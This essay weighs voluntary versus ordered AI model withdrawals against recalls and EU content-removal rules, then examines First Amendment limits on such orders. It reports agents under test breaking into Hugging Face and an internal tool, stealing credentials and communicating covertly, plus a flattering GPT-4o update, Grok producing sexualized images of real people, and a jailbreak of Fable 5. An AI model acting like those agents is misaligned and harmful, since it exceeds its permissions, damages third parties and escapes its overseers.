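Several differences besides being asked rather than ordered could explain why DeepSeek responded better to the Korean regulator than to the Italian one. The Korean regulator wanted much less, made its recommendation after DeepSeek had seen what happened in Italy, and could have followed up with binding measures. Both regulators were concerned with how a company handled personal data, where harm builds up over months, but fifteen days would be far too long if a model were helping someone attack a hospital.

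### Political pressure on Google and xAI

Gemma is a family of open-weight models that Google also offered in AI Studio, its website for trying out models. On October 30, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to Google that Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her. She demanded that Google shut the model down until the company could control it. The next night, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, explaining that it had never meant the model for people with factual questions.

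Blackburn had no power to order Google to withdraw Gemma, but Google acted in about a day. It removed only the version that the public was most likely to find. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and the weights stayed online. Removing that version may have been a sensible response to a false story about a real person, but it fell well short of the shutdown Blackburn had asked for.

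xAI faced much heavier pressure and took longer. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

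Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and set a deadline of January 9. That day, X limited image requests on the network to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11. Ofcom, which can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, opened a formal investigation on January 12. California's attorney general announced an investigation on January 14. The same day, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing for any user.

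Because so many governments acted at once, nobody can tell which of them led the company to restrict Grok, or whether bad publicity alone would have been enough. At the average rate in the campaign group's figures, Grok would have made more than a million sexualized images in the four days between Ofcom's first contact and the first restriction. Even the later restriction was incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested the separate Grok chatbot later that month, it still produced sexualized images for most of their prompts.

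xAI could have switched off image editing altogether on January 5 and kept the rest of Grok running. The harm was public, and few people disputed that it was harmful. The slow response therefore had little to do with weak evidence or technical difficulty, and it is the best recent example of a developer dragging its feet.

### Withdrawals that no government requested

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

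This is probably close to the best case for withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI agreed that the model was faulty, had a working version to replace it, and lost hardly any revenue. Even so, the company was slow to detect the fault. Some of its expert testers had thought before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good.

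Restoring a feature can take far longer than removing one. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature, because its historical scenes depicted people very inaccurately. Google brought the feature back in late August, at first only for paying subscribers.

Users can also push a developer to reverse a withdrawal. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some describing the old model as a lost friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and the company did so within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its own count, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

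OpenAI had removed the model for commercial reasons and was free to change its mind. A developer that withdrew a popular chatbot at a government's request would face the same protests, but it could blame the government. If the request were voluntary, users would know that the developer could have refused. A binding order would remove that objection, though it would not help users who depend on the model.

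### What the US government asked for in 2026

American officials made several requests in 2026, some much more demanding than others. The least demanding concerned one customer. In the spring, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, and officials approved it. The company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarized in Fortune. They also cite a source close to Anthropic who said the company cut off a global telecom company soon after the government asked. Other outlets identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

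Axios reported that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls over a foreign entity's access to Mythos, apparently in the same episode, so what looks like an ideal example of voluntary cooperation may not have been one. Anthropic may have complied because of the threat, because it shared the concern, or because losing one customer did it little harm.

About two weeks later, officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn from all users. They took about 75 minutes to reach Dario Amodei by phone, according to a Politico report relayed by the South Korean technology site Digital Today. Anthropic says it was then given a 90-minute deadline. By the company's account, about nine hours passed between the demand and the shutdown. The two sides argued for a little over four hours before the written directive arrived, and Anthropic needed most of the remaining time to switch the models off.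 A faster legal process could have saved the hours before the directive, but shortening the shutdown itself would have required better preparation.

The British member of Parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). These users had no warning, but they could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed online.

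Restoring the models took much longer than withdrawing them. After two weeks, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier for Fable 5, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognize the technique Amazon's researchers had used. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

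A narrow repair was possible, but Anthropic did not have it on June 12. A temporary block on all help with cybersecurity might have sufficed until then, if officials had accepted it. Anthropic has since set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks, and has promised to start countermeasures immediately once it confirms one of the most severe kind. It proposes to judge a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. This scale might shorten the next dispute if the government agrees to use it.

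Officials also began making their requests earlier. OpenAI agreed in June to limit GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release, and by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The request to keep new models from British testers followed in September, Reuters reported. Few customers relied on these models yet, so the cases can't show how developers would respond to a request to withdraw an established product.

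### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face from July 9 to 13, 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. The company knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not whose it was.

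According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask about the effects of the breach. On July 19, OpenAI discovered that agents had attacked Artifactory, a software storage tool on its own network, and began revoking the credentials they had obtained. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realized that the two incidents were the same.

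OpenAI started cutting off access 10 days after the attack began and six days after it ended. There had been earlier signs. According to its technical report, agents had used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. The cutoff began about two weeks after that outage. In August, OpenAI added restrictions on training and on research models' ability to run code.

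No authority appears to have asked OpenAI to stop anything during the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion. An authority probably could not have asked OpenAI to act, however, because neither the police nor Hugging Face knew which company to call. OpenAI identified itself publicly on July 21. California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A lawsuit may make developers more careful, but this one came four months after the attack ended.

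The attack also moved faster than most of the procedures that legislators and scholars have proposed. By Willison's account, the agents gained administrator control over several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours. In the illustrative timetable, a request backed by a reserve power also takes 13 hours to produce a withdrawal, and that assumes officials already know whose model is causing the harm. For an attack like this, automatic monitoring by the developer would matter far more than goodwill or a duty to obey orders.

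### What so few cases can show

The cases are strongest as evidence of what is technically possible, because one example can prove that something can be done. OpenAI's reversal of its GPT-4o update and Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 both show that a developer can remove a hosted model from a huge number of users within about a day.

Developers did at least part of what officials wanted without a formal order in four cases: DeepSeek in South Korea, Gemma, the telecom company's access to Mythos, and GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers refused half of all such requests, four in a row would still agree about once in 16 tries. Even if these cases were a random sample, they would be only moderate evidence that developers cooperate more reliably than that.

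The publicly known cases are far from a random sample. The public learned about the telecom company mainly because officials and Anthropic later had a larger dispute. Other developers may have granted or refused requests without either side disclosing them, and officials who dropped a request after a refusal would have had little reason to tell anyone. A refusal is most likely to become public when an order follows, as in June. The known cases could therefore make developers look either more or less cooperative than they are.

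Comparing orders with requests is also unreliable, because officials wanted different things in each case. Italy's order against OpenAI covered a whole service in one country, while South Korea's recommendation covered only new downloads of an app. The request that Anthropic granted meant losing one customer, while the one it refused would have meant losing its newest product. How much the developer stood to lose in each case could explain the different responses, even if legal duty had no effect.

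The Fable 5 case comes closest to a disputed request in a fast-moving emergency, but it is still uncertain whether there was an emergency. Semafor reported, in a story that Nolan summarized, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. If the suspicion was correct, voluntary cooperation failed in the only public case where attackers may have been using a model while its developer and the government argued. Otherwise, no public case yet shows what a developer would do in that position.

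## Evidence from product recalls and online content removal

Governments have dealt with far more contaminated food, faulty appliances and illegal posts than dangerous AI models. In 2024, the United States had 305 recall announcements for hazardous consumer products, according to Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home 2025* (2025). Some officials in these fields can only ask a company to act, while others can order it to, so comparing their records gives some idea of how much faster companies act when officials can compel them.

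### Meat inspectors and food recalls

The US Department of Agriculture regulates meat and poultry but can't order a company to recall them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The USDA's Authority to Recall Meat and Poultry Products*, the department can instead detain a product for up to 20 days, ask a court for permission to seize and destroy it, or withdraw its inspectors. Withdrawing inspectors is the strongest threat because a meat plant can't sell its products without them.

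In February 2008 a California slaughterhouse recalled 143.4 million pounds of beef, then the largest meat recall in US history. *Mandatory vs. voluntary recalls and FSMA*, a Feedstuffs column by a former leader of the US Department of Agriculture's food safety work, reports that the recall came within hours of the department's request. The health risk was remote, but officials had proof that animals had been entering the plant without proper inspection for more than two years. The owners also knew that officials could close the plant. The columnist prefers this method to a formal power to order recalls, which he or she expects would add days of procedure.

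The same threat achieved less in October 2013, when salmonella linked to Foster Farms chicken had sickened 278 people. The department gave the company three days to explain how it would fix the problem at three plants or risk losing its inspectors (Jalonick, 2013, *USDA warns CA poultry producer linked to outbreak*). Jalonick reported two days later that the company had changed its slaughtering and processing and that the plants had stayed open. But Foster Farms didn't recall any chicken until July 2014, when reported infections had reached 621 (Gerrard, 2014, *Foster Farms recalls products after link to Salmonella outbreak*). Some of the other 343 people may have fallen ill before October, but the outbreak clearly continued.

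The US Department of Agriculture probably never asked for a recall during the 2013 salmonella outbreak linked to chicken. A consumer advocate quoted in Food Safety News' *The Fight Over Chicken Salmonella and Adulterants* said investigators couldn't trace the illnesses to a particular production lot or day. Officials could threaten to close the plants, but they didn't know which chicken to have recalled. An AI office might face the same problem if it knew that attackers were using a company's models but didn't know which model or function they were using.

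The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most other food and has had the power to order recalls since 2011. Its procedure resembles the request-then-order system that supporters of a reserve power propose for AI. The FDA must first find a reasonable probability that a food breaks certain safety or labeling rules and will cause serious illness or death. It then sends the company a formal letter offering the chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company does not, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately. The company can have a hearing within two days, after which the FDA can order a recall.

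The FDA had used this power only once by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* (2026). The recall covered products containing kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, after some of the products tested positive for salmonella. On Friday, March 30, 2018, the FDA gave the manufacturer, Triangle Pharmanaturals, 24 hours to begin a voluntary recall. The company refused, and the FDA ordered the recall on April 3, a date confirmed in the agency's *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report to Congress*. The Feedstuffs columnist considers it a scandal that this took four days during an outbreak.

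In two earlier cases, companies recalled their products after the FDA had started the process but before it issued an order. The supplement maker USPlabs acted three days after receiving the formal letter. These cases are the best evidence from food that an unused power can speed up a recall. But the FDA had known about the USPlabs product since September 2013 and didn't start the process until November. In the other case, which involved contaminated pet food, it took five months.

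### Delays under the FDA's recall power

The long wait before the formal letter was typical of difficult cases. *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process* (2017), an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 30 voluntary recalls from the first years of the new power. Half of the companies took 29 days or more to begin a recall after the FDA learned of a possible hazard, and the average was 57 days. Two companies began before the FDA had learned of the hazard, and the slowest took 303 days.

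The auditors chose these 30 recalls from 1,557 because they looked risky or slow, so an ordinary recall was probably much faster. The audit doesn't compare them with recalls from before 2011, so it can't show whether the power made companies quicker. It does show that some companies were slow even with the power in place.

Companies that accepted the evidence acted quickly. One seller recalled its smoked salmon four days after the FDA reported that samples had tested positive for listeria. The company that took 303 days, Nutrex Research, disputed whether an ingredient in its supplement was legal, and it gave away free samples for more than eight months after receiving a warning letter. A cheese company agreed to stop distribution temporarily but then packaged and shipped cheese from a batch that had tested positive for listeria. Its owner later went to prison for 15 months.

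The FDA's preparation caused much of the delay. Before it could start a mandatory recall, its scientists had to complete a health hazard evaluation. In 12 cases, they finished the evaluation only after the company had begun its recall, and half of those evaluations took at least 111 days from when the FDA learned of the possible hazard. Staff also disagreed about how much evidence the law required. Some thought a "reasonable probability" of serious harm meant "water tight" proof, while others would have accepted less. FDA officials said they needed stronger evidence when a company was reluctant than when it agreed to a recall.

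A law on AI withdrawal could have the same effect. Once officials can issue a binding order, they may spend weeks collecting evidence to defend it at a hearing, instead of making an early request on weaker evidence. Legislators could reduce this risk by stating what evidence is enough for a short temporary order.

An unused power can also leave an agency unprepared. Congress gave the FDA a separate recall power over infant formula in 1980. More than 40 years later, HHS OIG's *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* found that the agency lacked sufficient procedures for starting a recall under that power.

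In 2026 the FDA did not use its power to order a recall even when a company openly refused its request for one. After an E. coli outbreak sickened nine people, mostly children under five, officials asked Raw Farm, a California dairy, to recall its unpasteurized cheddar. *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the company refused for several weeks. Seven of the eight patients investigators interviewed had consumed the brand's products, but Raw Farm pointed to 14,000 negative results from its own laboratory. It recalled about $1.5 million of cheese "under protest" on April 2. In a statement from the Office of Rep. DeLauro, members of Congress had urged the FDA to order a recall, and the agency gave no reason for not doing so.

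Raw Farm's position was much like Anthropic's in June 2026. Each company had its own technical evidence and believed that officials had wrongly blamed its product. Raw Farm could refuse for weeks because the FDA never sent an order, whereas the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic within hours. Both agencies had some legal power, so the difference in speed was due more to how willing each was to use that power than to the power itself.

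### The Peloton Tread+

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which is responsible for most household goods, can order a recall, but normally only after a formal hearing that can take years. It opened a case against Amazon in July 2021 and did not issue an order until July 2024. In practice the commission negotiates with companies and warns the public if they won't agree to a recall. The Public Interest Network counted 10 deaths and 31 injuries linked to products whose makers had refused a recall.

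The best-known recent refusal concerned the Tread+, a home treadmill from Peloton that could pull children under its rear roller. Peloton had imported and sold about 125,000. The dates below come mainly from the later settlement, CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), and from a statement that Peloton (2021) issued when the commission published its warning.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2018 onward | Peloton receives reports of the treadmill pulling in people, pets and objects |
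| March 3, 2021 | Peloton learns that a six-year-old child has died |
| March 4 | Peloton reports the hazard to the commission; it has more than 150 incidents on record, including 13 injuries |
| March 18 | John Foley, the chief executive, reminds owners to keep children and pets away |
| April 17 | The commission tells households with children to stop using the treadmill; Peloton calls the warning "inaccurate and misleading" the same morning |
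| April 19 | Peloton's shares fall 10% as the dispute grows |
| May 5 | Peloton stops sales, offers full refunds and apologizes |
| May to August | Peloton and its delivery companies distribute 38 of the recalled treadmills |
| January 5, 2023 | The commission announces that Peloton will pay a penalty of $19,065,000 |

The recall came 62 days after Peloton's report and 18 days after the warning. Foley at first dismissed the idea of stopping sales, according to *Peloton shares tank as feud with consumer agency over treadmills heats up* (Wahba, 2021). In the joint recall announcement (CPSC, 2021), he admitted that the company had made a mistake in its first response to the commission's request. The commission's acting chairman attributed the recall to "weeks of intense negotiation".

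Publicity was probably the main reason Peloton changed its mind, since the commission had not ordered anything. In *Peloton Recall* (2021), the consumer group Consumer Reports credited the warning with getting the company to negotiate, but argued that the delay had left people at risk and that the commission needed stronger recall powers. Even issuing the warning was difficult. The commission normally has to notify a company and wait before naming it in public, as PIRG's *Why the CPSC can't do enough to protect consumers from dangerous products* explains, and the law required the commission to include Peloton's denial in its own press release.

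Peloton later paid penalties of $16,025,000 for reporting the hazard late and $3,040,000 for distributing 38 recalled treadmills, or $80,000 for each one. It admitted no wrongdoing. Neither penalty was for its refusal, which was legal, so the fine for refusing in the earlier calculation, *F*, was zero. The damage to the company's reputation, *S*, was enough to bring about the recall. That damage grew because parents could watch a video of the hazard and understand it immediately.

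A public warning would be riskier for an AI model than for a treadmill. Treadmill owners can protect their children by unplugging the machine, but a hospital can't protect itself by giving up a chatbot that somebody else is using to attack it. A warning about a jailbreak could also lead more attackers to look for the jailbreak.

Recalling physical goods also takes longer than cutting off a hosted model. Peloton couldn't remove the treadmills from people's homes remotely, and much recalled food has already been eaten. But Peloton could have stopped sales on the first of its 62 days, and most of that time went to arguing over whether to act, which can take just as long with a hosted model.

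### A reward for acting early

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) gets faster results from companies that come forward themselves. Under its Fast Track program, a company must stop selling the product immediately and be ready to begin a recall within 20 working days. In return, CPSC staff don't make a preliminary finding that the product is defective. CPSC OIG's *Fast Track Audit Report* (2017) found the program effective and noted that many companies had already stopped selling the defective product.

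Peloton's recall took about 44 working days from its report, more than twice the Fast Track limit, and sales continued throughout. This comparison exaggerates what the program achieves, because companies join when they already want to recall a product, so Fast Track attracts the easiest cases. It speeds up those recalls but gives officials no way to deal with an unwilling company. In 2020, GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the commission set priorities by the risk to consumers and better manage how quickly it responds.

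The reward could still suit AI developers, who also have reasons to avoid an official finding of fault. An AI office could agree not to publish a formal hazard finding if a developer disabled the dangerous function within hours and fixed it by an agreed date. The office would still need to record the flaw and tell other developers about it.

The Peloton settlement suggests that the arrangement would also need penalties for failing to report, because a reward for prompt reporting works better when officials can impose them. Peloton had to report its hazard by law, yet it waited more than two years after the first incidents, and the commission eventually penalized it.

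### Hate speech and terrorist content in the EU

Online platforms are closer to AI services in one respect, because they can remove something worldwide without collecting anything. In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission on a voluntary code against illegal hate speech. They promised to review most valid reports within 24 hours and remove posts where necessary. Outside organizations then tested them by reporting posts for several weeks and recording the results, which the Commission published:

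| Results published | Reports assessed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The companies more than doubled both rates in just over a year without any binding EU order, but they were under pressure from governments. After the poor first results, Věra Jourová, the responsible European commissioner, warned that the companies would have to improve quickly to show that a voluntary approach could work. In June 2017 Germany passed a law that required large social networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. The threat of regulation probably helped, although the companies were also hiring moderators and improving their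 software.

Legal pressure is a weaker explanation for the later decline. The share of reports assessed within 24 hours fell by 26 percentage points in two years, even though Germany's law was still in force and the EU was negotiating the Digital Services Act, which would introduce much larger fines. The figures are not strictly comparable, because new companies had joined the code and the reported posts varied from year to year, but they suggest that companies' voluntary performance can deteriorate once initial political attention fades. In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised code under the Digital Services Act, with a target of assessing at least two-thirds of reports from designated monitors within 24 hours.

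The EU chose binding orders for terrorist content. Since June 2022, a national authority has been able to order a company to remove a post, or block access to it across the EU, within one hour. If it is the company's first order, the authority must normally contact it at least 12 hours in advance to explain the procedure. Companies that systematically miss the deadline can be fined up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

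By the end of 2023 the Commission knew of at least 349 one-hour removal orders, all from six of the EU's 27 countries, and reported that most had led to quick removal. Police still send far more requests, which companies may refuse. Unlike the FDA's recall power, the one-hour order works partly because regular use teaches companies and officials how to handle it. It is still hard to say how much time the legal duty saves, because the hate-speech figures are not directly comparable. They count reports from campaign groups about posts whose legality was often debatable, whereas an order comes from an authority that has already decided the post is illegal.

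Fast removal also makes mistakes harder to catch. In April 2019, before the regulation existed, the Internet Archive, an American digital library, reported that in about a week it had received more than 550 mistaken requests to remove supposed terrorist propaganda. A French police unit had sent the requests through a system run by Europol, the EU's police agency. The requests covered scholarly articles and pages leading to whole collections of books. Because the library was not obliged to comply, it could check the requests and leave the material online. A one-hour removal order would have required it to take the pages down before disputing the mistake.

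Broader evidence on wrongful removal is less certain. In 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined comments deleted from Facebook and YouTube pages in France, Germany and Sweden, and judged 87.5% to 99.7% of them legal, depending on the country and platform. Platforms may delete legal comments under their own rules, and users delete some themselves, so the study can't show how many were removed because of government pressure. It still suggests that a high removal rate is a poor measure of success.

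A mistaken order against a popular AI model could interrupt thousands of businesses that had nothing to do with the alleged hazard, and some might never recover their losses. By comparison, wrongly removing a single post usually harms its author and readers, and the platform can easily restore the post. A one-hour limit could be reasonable for closing an attacker's account or blocking one known jailbreak prompt, but applying it to a whole model would be more like giving Facebook an hour to shut down its entire network because of some illegal posts.

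### Whether power works by use or by threat

Legal power seems to have made companies act faster when officials were ready to use it within days. The Californian slaughterhouse recalled its beef within hours when its owners faced losing their inspectors, and USPlabs acted three days after a formal letter. Both companies complied before officials used their full power, as the theory of reserve powers predicts. Where companies had less reason to expect quick action, the existence of a legal power did little to speed them up. Nutrex resisted for 303 days and Raw Farm for weeks, although the FDA could have started the process against either.

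These are only a few cases, and other differences between them could explain some of the results. The slaughterhouse faced clear evidence of illegal conduct, while Nutrex had at least a legal argument. Bad publicity can also end a refusal, as it did with Peloton, but that took 18 days in a case where a child had died.

Officials can best make a threat believable by taking an early formal step that requires little effort. The FDA does this when it sends a company a letter setting a deadline and explaining exactly what will follow. The agency weakened the letter's effect by taking months to prepare the evidence. To get results faster than the FDA, an AI office would need technical staff who could test a model within hours and who had agreed on a standard of evidence before the emergency.

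The office would also benefit from controlling something developers need every day, as the meat inspectors do. A license that officials could suspend might serve this purpose, and the licensing system proposed in the MONITOR Act could provide one. But inspectors are powerful because the whole plant must close without them, including production lines that have no problems. An AI office would also need a way to suspend permission for a single model or function.

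## Free-speech limits on withdrawal orders

A chatbot developer might argue that an order to withdraw its model violates its freedom of speech, which a company ordered to recall contaminated beef can't do. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and a chatbot mainly produces text. The developer could therefore ask a court to strike down the order even if Congress had clearly authorized it. The amendment restrains only the government, so a developer that withdraws a model voluntarily, without pressure from officials, violates nobody's constitutional rights.

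The strength of a developer's free-speech case against a withdrawal order depends on whether the order restricts the hosted service, the outputs customers read, or the model's weights, which are a kind of computer code. Courts have different rules for businesses, words and code, and they haven't settled how those rules apply to AI.

### Levels of scrutiny and prior restraint

A judge would first ask whether the First Amendment covers what the government has restricted. If it doesn't, the restriction usually needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

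If the amendment does apply, the government has to meet a harder test. Judges use intermediate scrutiny when the government's reason is unrelated to what anyone is communicating. The government then needs an important aim and can't burden substantially more speech than that aim requires. Judges use strict scrutiny when the government restricts speech because of its content. The government then needs a compelling aim and has to show that no milder measure would work. It usually loses under strict scrutiny, and almost always loses if it singled out one side of a debate.

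Under these tests, both narrow and broad orders raise free-speech objections. If a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus, the narrowest remedy is to block answers about that subject, but this defines the forbidden speech by its topic. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that such filtering would face strict scrutiny and think it could pass. A complete shutdown is not limited to a topic, but it also removes millions of harmless answers, and a judge would still see that officials had acted because of what the model writes.

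A withdrawal order might also be a prior restraint, meaning that the government forbids communication in advance instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

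In 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*, the government persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to bar a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

Licensing systems are also prior restraints, but courts will accept them if the procedure is fair. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court struck the system down because a cinema owner could wait months for a court to review a refusal. The Court required the censor to go to court quickly and prove its case, and allowed only a brief ban in the meantime. Mark and Scher believe that judges would treat a system for approving AI models in the same way. A system that does not consider content may not need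 all these safeguards.

### Model weights as code

The leading cases on code grew out of government attempts to control encryption and copying. In *Bernstein* (1999), a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a license. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. It held that source code, the human-readable version of a program, was expressive in the way cryptographers used it. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding precedent.

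In *Junger* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court chose intermediate scrutiny to account for what the program could do. In *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit used the same test to uphold a ban on posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It accepted that programmers communicate with one another through code, including object code, the version that machines run. But it held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are not speech.

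A ruling from February 2026 gives developers less protection. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files that let people make untraceable guns on 3D printers, and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed residents. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with "no actual or intended expressive use". The company had to show how it used the code to express something, and it had declined a chance to add the necessary facts to its complaint. Knapp (2026) reports in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* that the court refused a rehearing in April. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the appeals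 courts now disagree about when the amendment covers code.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers read and discuss the algorithms, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. Krause points out in an opinion that the Ninth Circuit had expressed no view on object code, because it had no evidence that anyone used object code expressively. The Second Circuit did protect object code that programmers share with each other, so the question is more open than Mark and Scher suggest.

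The developer of a hosted model has a weak free-speech argument based on the weights alone, because it keeps them secret and so isn't using them to communicate with anyone. The developer of an open-weight model has a stronger argument, because researchers download the weights to study and discuss how the model works. A court might therefore apply intermediate scrutiny to an order to take down the official download. The developer could also argue that the order restricted speech for little benefit, since existing copies would stay in circulation.

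### The service as a product

Government lawyers would prefer to argue that a withdrawal order regulates a business and affects speech only incidentally. They could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore for a year because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the closure raised no First Amendment issue, because the law targeted prostitution and would have applied to any building used for it. An order to shut down a model because its agents were breaking into hospital networks would resemble that closure. Under *Corley*, the commands that an agent sends to another computer probably aren't speech. The comparison to *Arcara* fails if the danger comes from what people read in the model's answers.

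*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the closest precedent for removing a popular online service. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American distribution. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, and it used intermediate scrutiny because Congress had a reason unrelated to content, which was to keep China from collecting data on about 170 million American users. The government had also argued that China could manipulate what users saw, but the Court held that the concern about data was enough to support the law.

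The TikTok case shows that a law can survive a free-speech challenge even if it shuts down a service millions of people use to speak. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and depended on a foreign adversary's control of the app. TikTok's owner could also keep the service available by selling it. An AI developer would need a comparable way to keep its model available, such as fixing the dangerous function.

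Developers would rely more on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social networks could moderate posts. The Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts but explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A developer makes somewhat similar choices when it trains a model to use a certain tone or refuse certain requests. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but wrote separately that a company might not be expressing itself if it let an AI tool decide which posts were hateful. That doubt applies even more to a chatbot, because its developer doesn't see most answers before users do.

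Lower courts are still defining the scope of *Moody*. In June 2026, a Florida judge again described moderation as protected but declined to decide the case without a trial, according to Masnick and Gellis in *facial challenge*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt. Two months later, a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies. The judge treated a platform's decisions to block posts as protected, but not its decisions to recommend them, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly disagrees with the ruling.

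*Moody* also made it harder to strike down an entire law before anyone has applied it, because the challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A developer might therefore have to wait for a withdrawal order before it could win. If so, judges would first examine the constitutional questions during an emergency.

### Outputs and the right to receive them

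A developer's best First Amendment argument against a withdrawal order rests on the model's outputs. Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, are inclined to think that the First Amendment protects these outputs. They reason that a model has no constitutional rights, but its creators do. They consider the rights of users more important, because users have a right to hear what the model produces and to use it for their own speech. The Supreme Court has long recognized the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda, although the foreign writers had no First Amendment rights.

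Volokh (2024) writes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that even if a model's answers were protected speech, the usual exceptions, such as defamation, would still apply.

Salib (2024) takes the opposite view in *AI outputs are not protected speech*, arguing that nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when a model answers a question. Developers design models to produce almost any statement, including ones they never thought of or would reject. The user doesn't write the answer either, just as someone who asks a librarian a question doesn't write the reply. Salib accepts that people have some right to listen and to use tools for speaking, but he thinks these rights call for lighter scrutiny. He worries that full protection could make safety laws impossible to enforce, with consequences for humanity that "could be dire".

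Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, worries more about governments, arguing that outputs are speech and that protecting them is clearly better than letting officials decide which answers a model may give. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that only some of what developers do is expressive and that there is "no extreme answer".

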